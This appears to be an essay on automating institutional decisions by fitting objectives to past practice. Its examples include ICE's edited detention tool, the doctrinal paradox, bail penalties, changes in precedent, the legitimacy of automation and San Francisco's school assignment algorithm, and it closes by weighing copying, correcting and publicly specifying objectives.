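The human signature is a stronger safeguard if the arbitrator reads the documents and reaches a conclusion before looking at the draft, because the parties then get an independent judgement. An arbitrator who reads the draft first may be persuaded by its reasoning and miss what it left out. Afrouzi would require arbitrators to reconsider each case from scratch, but this would remove much of the saving in time.

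The Association's statements describe how it built the system and who is responsible for the awards, but they are not evidence that the awards are right. A fair test would give the same files to arbitrators who had not seen the drafts and measure whether they disagreed with the system more often than with each other. Including deliberately inflated claims would show whether the system rewards them.

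### A detention tool that officials edited

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which arrests and detains people for deportation, uses a risk tool that assesses whether a person is likely to abscond or endanger the public. The tool's recommendations came from rules, not from a model fitted to past decisions, and officers can depart from them. Officials edited the rules to fit enforcement policy. In 2017 they removed the tool's ability to recommend release, and releases fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent.

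Releases fell from about 100 to about 50 per 1,000 decisions. Enforcement policy became stricter in the same year, so officers might have released fewer people even with the old tool. Some officers still released people when the tool could not recommend it, but the size of the drop suggests that many either relied on the recommendation or had come under the same pressure as the people who edited the tool.

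The edit could be made without any evidence that immigrants had become more dangerous. Suppose a woman with a settled address and no criminal record scores low for both kinds of risk. Before the edit, the tool could recommend her release. Afterwards, she could receive the same scores without that recommendation. An auditor who checked only whether the scores predicted absconding would find nothing wrong, because the edit changed how the tool turned scores into recommendations.

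The tool therefore reflected the goals of the officials who controlled its rules, without needing to learn those goals from officers' decisions. It could work against the judgement of an officer who would otherwise have released someone. The Board of Parole also edited its grid, but it published the guidelines for comment. It also sent prisoners the ranges and scores it had used, so a prisoner who lost four months because of a missing point could see which point it was.

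An engineer who trained a system on the detention decisions made after 2017 would have data with few releases, even of people with low scores. If the engineer assumed that officers had been free to follow the evidence of risk, the fitted objective would make them appear extremely afraid of letting anyone abscond. To avoid that mistake, the engineer would need both the officers' decisions and a dated record of every change to the tool's rules.

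## How a learned objective differs from an institution's values

Even if the engineer got a dated record of every rule change and each officer's real estimates of risk, and used them to recover every officer's aims exactly, the agency's values could still differ from those aims. An institution has to turn many people's views into one decision, and its law forbids some of those people's aims.

### Three judges and one contract

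Three judges hear a claim that a builder broke a contract. The builder must pay damages only if the contract was valid and the builder broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the builder breach it? | Is the builder liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three judges accept the same law and apply it correctly to their own findings. Most of them think the contract was valid and most think the builder breached it, yet most would rule for the builder. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who studied such cases in the 1980s and 1990s, called this the *doctrinal paradox*.

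The builder wins if the court counts votes on the outcome, as appeal courts in common-law countries usually do, but loses if the court votes on each issue and applies the law to the answers. A system fitted to the judges' votes on liability would favour the builder, while one fitted to their findings on the two issues could favour the other side. Better information about the judges would not resolve this difference, because the table already contains everything they think about the case.

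Averaging doesn't avoid the choice either, because the result depends on whether the engineer rounds before combining the issues. Only one judge in three finds liability. Two in three say yes on each issue, and multiplying those shares gives 4/9, which is still less than half. But if the engineer first rounds each issue to the majority's answer, the result is liability.

The choice also affects what people can infer from the ruling. Suppose a second builder used an identical contract and admits the breach. Adams and Baker would find that builder liable. Suppose a third builder behaved exactly as the first did, but under a contract that everybody accepts as valid. Adams and Cole would find that builder liable. A lawyer who read only the two later rulings would expect the first builder to have lost.

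The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from each judge, give every judge equal influence, and settle each question in the same way, using only the judges' answers to that question. No such procedure always produces complete and consistent answers to questions linked like these. A court can avoid the problem by dropping one of the conditions. For example, it can vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results, but it then ignores what the judges think about liability.

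Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges in this position should vote openly on which method to use. Something close to this happened in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a murder case in the US Supreme Court. On their own views, five of the nine justices would have let the conviction stand. Four thought the defendant's confession was voluntary, and a fifth thought it was coerced but had made no difference to the verdict. Justice Anthony Kennedy was one of the four, but he accepted the majority's finding of coercion and cast the deciding vote for a new trial. An analyst who saw only his vote would probably conclude that he thought the confession was coerced.

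Officials who decide separately can also share an institution's aim and fail to achieve it, because each controls only part of the result. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes employment agencies in which policymakers choose an algorithm to serve a social goal and officials in each region make the final decisions about jobseekers. Suppose the goal is to narrow the gap between a town with 60 percent employment and one with 80 percent. If the official in each town raises employment by five points, the gap is still 20 points. An objective fitted to their decisions would be to raise local employment, which is sensible but is not the policymakers' goal.

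### Habits in the record and limits in the law

An exact model of officials' aims would include the ones their institution rejects. If some New York judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the model would include that standard. It would also include an appeal judge's reluctance to annoy colleagues by dissenting, and a hearing officer's wish to finish the morning's cases. These all affect decisions, but no statute requires a court to pursue them.

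Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that if officials can freely override an algorithm, the policymakers who chose it have no control over the values the agency serves in practice. An agency that trained its next system on those overrides would make them part of the system's goal. Some would be worth keeping, because officials may know things about a jobseeker that aren't in the algorithm's data. But the policymakers would need to examine the reasons for the overrides before deciding which to keep.

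Even a record with no unlawful motives can mislead an engineer about the law. Most learned objectives are sums, so enough of one good outcome can make up for a bad one. Statutes and rights often work instead as limits that rule out some options and leave the judge to choose among the rest.

Suppose a statute forbids detention before trial for offences that carry no prison sentence, and judges have always obeyed it. An analyst who doesn't know about the statute sees that judges release even high-risk defendants on these charges, and explains this by adding a penalty for detaining them to the system's objective. As before, a needless detention counts as a loss of 1 and a missed appearance as a loss of 1.5, so detaining someone with a risk p of missing court reduces the expected loss by 1.5p − (1 − p). If the riskiest such defendant in the record had a risk of 0.8, the reduction would have been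 1.0, so any penalty above 1.0 fits every past decision. The analyst chooses 1.1. For a new defendant with a risk of 0.9, the reduction is 1.25, which exceeds the penalty, so the system recommends an illegal detention.

Raising the penalty to 2 would fix this example, since detention can never save more than 1.5. But if someone later adds another benefit of detention to the objective, such as protecting a witness, the total benefit could exceed 2. With an infinite penalty, the system would release everyone, because every file has some small chance of containing the wrong charge and every detention would therefore have an infinite expected penalty.

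An engineer could require instead that no more than 1 percent of detentions break the rule. That would limit the system's average behaviour, but each person in the 1 percent has the same right to be released as everyone else. Courts deal with uncertainty about the charge by letting a lawyer see and dispute it before the judge rules.

Rights are also hard to learn from common behaviour because they protect people whom a majority would treat worse. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, calls large language models "majoritarian machines" because they tend to reproduce the most common view in their training data. Caputo compares them with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge, who generally respects majority opinion but gives it little or no weight when serious constitutional rights are at stake. A system would need a similar higher-order principle to determine when an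 ordinary preference no longer counts. Caputo suggests writing such principles into a model's instructions and marking them as superior, but says it isn't clear how to make a model consider them first.

### When a court changes its mind

In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court allowed the government to punish speech that created a "clear and present danger". Fifty years later, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, it replaced this test with a more protective one, which allows punishment only if the speech is intended and likely to produce "imminent lawless action".

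A system trained on free-speech rulings up to 1968 might apply the old test accurately, but nothing in that accuracy would lead it to abandon the test. Adding *Brandenburg* to the data would not solve the problem. If the record contained 200 rulings under the old test and one under the new, a system that ignored the new one would still match 200 of the 201. A lawyer would follow the single ruling because it came later and from the highest court. An engineer can program the system to do the same, but the priority of later rulings comes from the legal system's rules about authority and can't be found by counting cases.

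A model might learn to predict when courts overrule themselves, perhaps from new appointments or a growing number of dissents. But those signs wouldn't justify overruling a precedent. A judge who said the court must abandon an old test because two new colleagues disliked it would have explained the change without justifying it.

The most promising reply is that a system could learn the value behind a practice and use it to criticise the practice. One congregation may remove head coverings during prayer and another may require them, both out of piety. A system that copied the first congregation would behave badly in the second, while one that understood piety might adapt. Caputo draws on Dworkin's view that practices can change, and even reverse, while the value they serve stays the same. But the speech rulings up to 1968 would have fitted several values, including protecting national security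 and tolerating any speech short of immediate harm. The Court had to choose among these values in *Brandenburg*.

When Congress passes a statute to overturn a court's interpretation, it tells judges that they extended their precedents in the wrong direction, and a system fitted to those precedents would repeat the mistake.

The possibility of overruling also limits one of Caputo's proposals. Caputo suggests that a model trained on earlier cases could check whether a judge's decision plausibly extends them, which would make it harder for judges to present their policy preferences as law. Such a model could usefully flag surprising rulings for review. But it would have flagged *Brandenburg* as well as a ruling made in bad faith, and someone would have to read the reasons to tell them apart. Caputo accepts that the model would need some account of how the law changes and when it should.

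### Who is entitled to set the objective

A judge who retires on Friday has the same aims on Saturday but can no longer send anyone to jail. The power came from the office, so a company's software with an exact copy of the judge's aims wouldn't have it either. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) distinguishes this question of *legitimacy*, or what entitles the people who control an automated system to make its decisions, from the more familiar question of whether the decisions are fair.

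Engineers who fit an objective to past decisions make many choices that look technical but determine policy, such as whether to combine votes or findings in the contract case and how large to make the penalty in the bail example. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, warns that programmers who have to turn a vague policy into code may end up making policy without the authority to do so. This problem may be harder to see when the objective comes from data, because there is no written policy to compare the code with.

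The chapter also distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary decision, following the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman. A decision is arbitrary in one sense if officials apply their criteria inconsistently, and in another if there is no good reason for the criteria. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is arbitrary only in the second sense. Replacing the magistrates of Harris County with one learned rule would end their disagreements, but the county would still owe defendants a reason for the rule. It would owe them more justification than a private firm would, because defendants can't take their cases to a competing court.

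People affected by a decision also need a way to object. The chapter describes an automated assessment in which an assessor recorded that a disabled person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. A human reviewer who knew this would see that the answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the software had no place for the information. A system that learned past officials' objective perfectly would have the same weakness if its form left out what those officials could see.

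Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue more broadly against systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, and assessed each against seven objections. One objection is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A court that can predict who will miss a hearing may overlook ways to help them attend. Another is that the measured outcome differs from what the institution cares about, as when a system predicts arrests instead of crimes. They also argue that giving people a real chance to contest a decision takes up much of the time automation was supposed to save.

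Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every system. They conclude that such systems are presumptively illegitimate, so developers should have to justify them before critics have to prove harm. The case for this is strongest when a public body imposes a serious burden on people who can't go elsewhere, as in pretrial detention. But the evidence for individual objections varies. For many of the 56 pairs of objection and system, Wang and colleagues relied on studies of similar systems or on their own analysis, and they chose the eight systems partly because those systems were consequential.

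They treat systems that copy human judgements as a separate category, with all the limitations of those judgements except inconsistency. A bail system with a recovered objective would belong in both categories, because it would take its objective from past judges and use predictions about the defendant to pursue it. Both sets of objections would therefore apply.

Wang and colleagues' minimum test for legitimacy is whether a system delivers the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise. Passing that test wouldn't settle who should choose the objective, because an agency could buy a perfectly accurate system and still give away a decision that belonged to the legislature. Wang and colleagues say elsewhere that these systems can shift authority from public representatives to technical experts, and that agencies often fail to notice that they are delegating policy when they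 buy one.

### The case for learning from practice

Statutes are still an incomplete guide to an institution's values. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who write rules can't foresee every case or know in advance exactly what they will want when an unforeseen one arises. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but the people who wrote it may never have considered a toy car or a wheelchair. Decisions about such cases add something the text doesn't contain. Similarly, a bail statute may have no provision for a defendant who missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, but experienced magistrates know what to do.

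Stated values can also be insincere. A legislature may declare rehabilitation a priority and then provide no money for treatment. How officials spend the money they have may be better evidence of the government's priorities. But a public commitment can bind an institution even if nobody meant it, because people can quote it in court or at an election. Treating the government's behaviour as its real value would excuse it from that commitment.

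The law professor Cass Sunstein, whose work Caputo sets against Dworkin's, trusts particular judgements more than general principles. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree that two cases are alike and should be decided the same way. Sunstein calls these *incompletely theorized agreements*, and they allow people with different values to live under the same law. He illustrates the danger of general principles with *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the involuntary sterilisation of a woman in a state institution. Holmes appealed to the public welfare, and Sunstein argues that he should have tested that principle against narrower ones that could also explain the earlier cases.

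This is a good argument for checking principles against cases, but it doesn't support learning from cases alone. *Buck v. Bell* became a precedent, so a system fitted to the Court's rulings would learn from it too. Sunstein also accepts that any two cases are alike in countless ways. Someone has to decide which similarities matter, and Sunstein later conceded that people can't do this by analogy without some theory.

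Dworkin's method gives past decisions an important but limited role. A judge considers several principles that might explain the precedents and discards those that fit too few of the important ones. From the rest, the judge chooses the principle that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo stresses that this differs from statistical fit, because Dworkin also discards explanations that state no principle of justice. Suppose "refuse bonds to everyone under 25" matches 85 percent of a magistrate's rulings and "refuse bonds to people likely to flee" matches 80 percent. Dworkin's judge would discard the first rule, though a statistician might prefer it, because being young isn't a reason to be in jail.

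Dworkin's method still depends on the judge's own sense of justice. He accepted that each judge would develop a somewhat different working conception of the law, so two conscientious judges could extend the same precedents differently. An engineer who built a system to follow this method would have to choose which judge's conception to use.

Caputo would answer this by involving the public. Residents could choose principles such as fairness, and a language model could then generate borderline cases for them to decide, such as whether to treat a defendant who forgot a court date like one who left the state. If people who had chosen different principles agreed about a case, the system could rely on their agreement without settling why they agreed. Caputo presents this combination of Dworkin's principles and Sunstein's cases as a proposal that still needs experiments.

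### San Francisco's school assignment system

An institution can also fail when it starts from its stated values instead of its past decisions. In 2011, San Francisco's school district introduced a new way of assigning children to schools. Its policy listed three main goals: reversing racial isolation in schools, giving children equitable access to opportunities, and making the process transparent. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) examines what went wrong.

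Families ranked as many schools as they liked, anywhere in the city. The district gave priority first to siblings of current pupils, then to children from neighbourhoods whose schools had the lowest test scores. It assigned places using a version of the *top trading cycles* algorithm. In its basic form, the algorithm links each child to their favourite school that still has places, and each school to the child with the highest priority there. Following these links eventually leads to a loop, and every child in the loop gets the school they are linked to. The algorithm then removes those children and repeats the process with the rest.

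Economists had proved that this algorithm satisfies preferences efficiently and that families can't gain by misreporting them. But in December 2018 the Board of Education voted to replace the system after finding that segregation had increased since it was introduced. Many schools had become more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them.

The algorithm could work perfectly and still produce this result. Suppose two schools have 100 places each, and 100 white children prefer one school while 100 Black children prefer the other. Every child gets their first choice, and the schools are completely segregated. Priority for disadvantaged children changes nothing, because priority only matters when a school has more applicants than places.

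San Francisco families' school preferences differed by race and income. In 2017, 96 percent of the kindergarten applicants with priority for disadvantaged neighbourhoods got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of other applicants. The priority was very successful at satisfying preferences. But the children with priority enrolled in schools where an average of 45.0 percent of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2 percent at other children's schools. The priority may still have helped them, since the average at their neighbourhood schools was 31.6 percent.

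Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents and read online discussions to find out why school choice had not done more. One parent with no car said she could not take a young child with special needs to a school three blocks uphill in the rain. She could have ranked that school first, but she could not have used a place there. Other parents described touring schools as a full-time job. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, which most called "the lottery", so the district had not achieved its goal of transparency either.

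This evidence has gaps. The interviews included few of the low-income, Black and Hispanic families whose choices most needed explaining. The rise in segregation also doesn't prove that the algorithm caused it, because the city and its schools may have changed in other ways. The mismatch between the goal and the objective is clearer. The district wanted integrated schools but adopted an algorithm that optimised for families' ranked choices. Satisfying those choices did not integrate the schools, even though the district had a direct record of what families would choose, which no analyst has for a judge.

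### Copying, correcting or specifying

An institution that wants to automate some of its decisions could copy its past practice, correct that practice, or write a new objective in public and check it against the record of past decisions.

Copying past decisions takes the least work, and it preserves knowledge that nobody has written down. It is easiest to defend where officials nearly always agree and someone can quickly reverse a mistake. For bail, it would preserve the magistrates' unlawful motives along with their experience, and the only reason the county could give a defendant for a decision would be that magistrates used to rule this way.

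Correcting practice removes only the faults that someone notices, as when the Sentencing Commission raised sentences for fraud to match those for theft. Patterns that nobody examines stay in the system. Corrections also require a standard from outside the record. They can serve the people who control the system, as with the immigration detention tool, and those people may lack the authority to make them or may not make them publicly.

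Publishing the objective makes the people who wrote it accountable for it. A county could publish the weight it gives to a missed appearance, list the legal limits separately so that no benefit can outweigh them, and then run the system on old cases without acting on the results. Where the system and the magistrates disagreed, reviewers could read the file to find out why. The magistrate may have made a mistake or known something that the database omits, or the county may have left a value out of the objective. If magistrates had repeatedly released lone parents, for example, the county could decide whether to add the welfare of children and explain its decision. Estimates of implied welfare weights could provide a similar check on spending programmes.

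San Francisco might have benefited from this kind of trial. The district had run school choice systems for decades, so if it had kept earlier applications, it could have tried the new algorithm on them and counted the pupils of each race assigned to each school. Families might have ranked schools differently under the new rules, so the district would also have needed to keep checking the actual numbers after 2011.

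A public process has its own weaknesses. Anthropic asked about a thousand people to propose and vote on principles for its models, and ended up with 75. Caputo notes that most participants supported these principles, but that they would govern the model even for people who had voted against them. A county that chose its bail policy this way would still need constitutional rights that the vote could not remove, and courts to enforce them.

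The county's elected council may also fail to agree on a weight. Suppose some members favour a weight that sets the threshold for detention at a risk of 0.5, and others favour one that sets it at 0.2. As with a range of fitted objectives, the system could release people below 0.2, whom every member would release, and the prosecutor could appeal. Everyone else would go to a judge. All the members might want to detain people above 0.5, but those defendants are entitled to a hearing before they lose their liberty.
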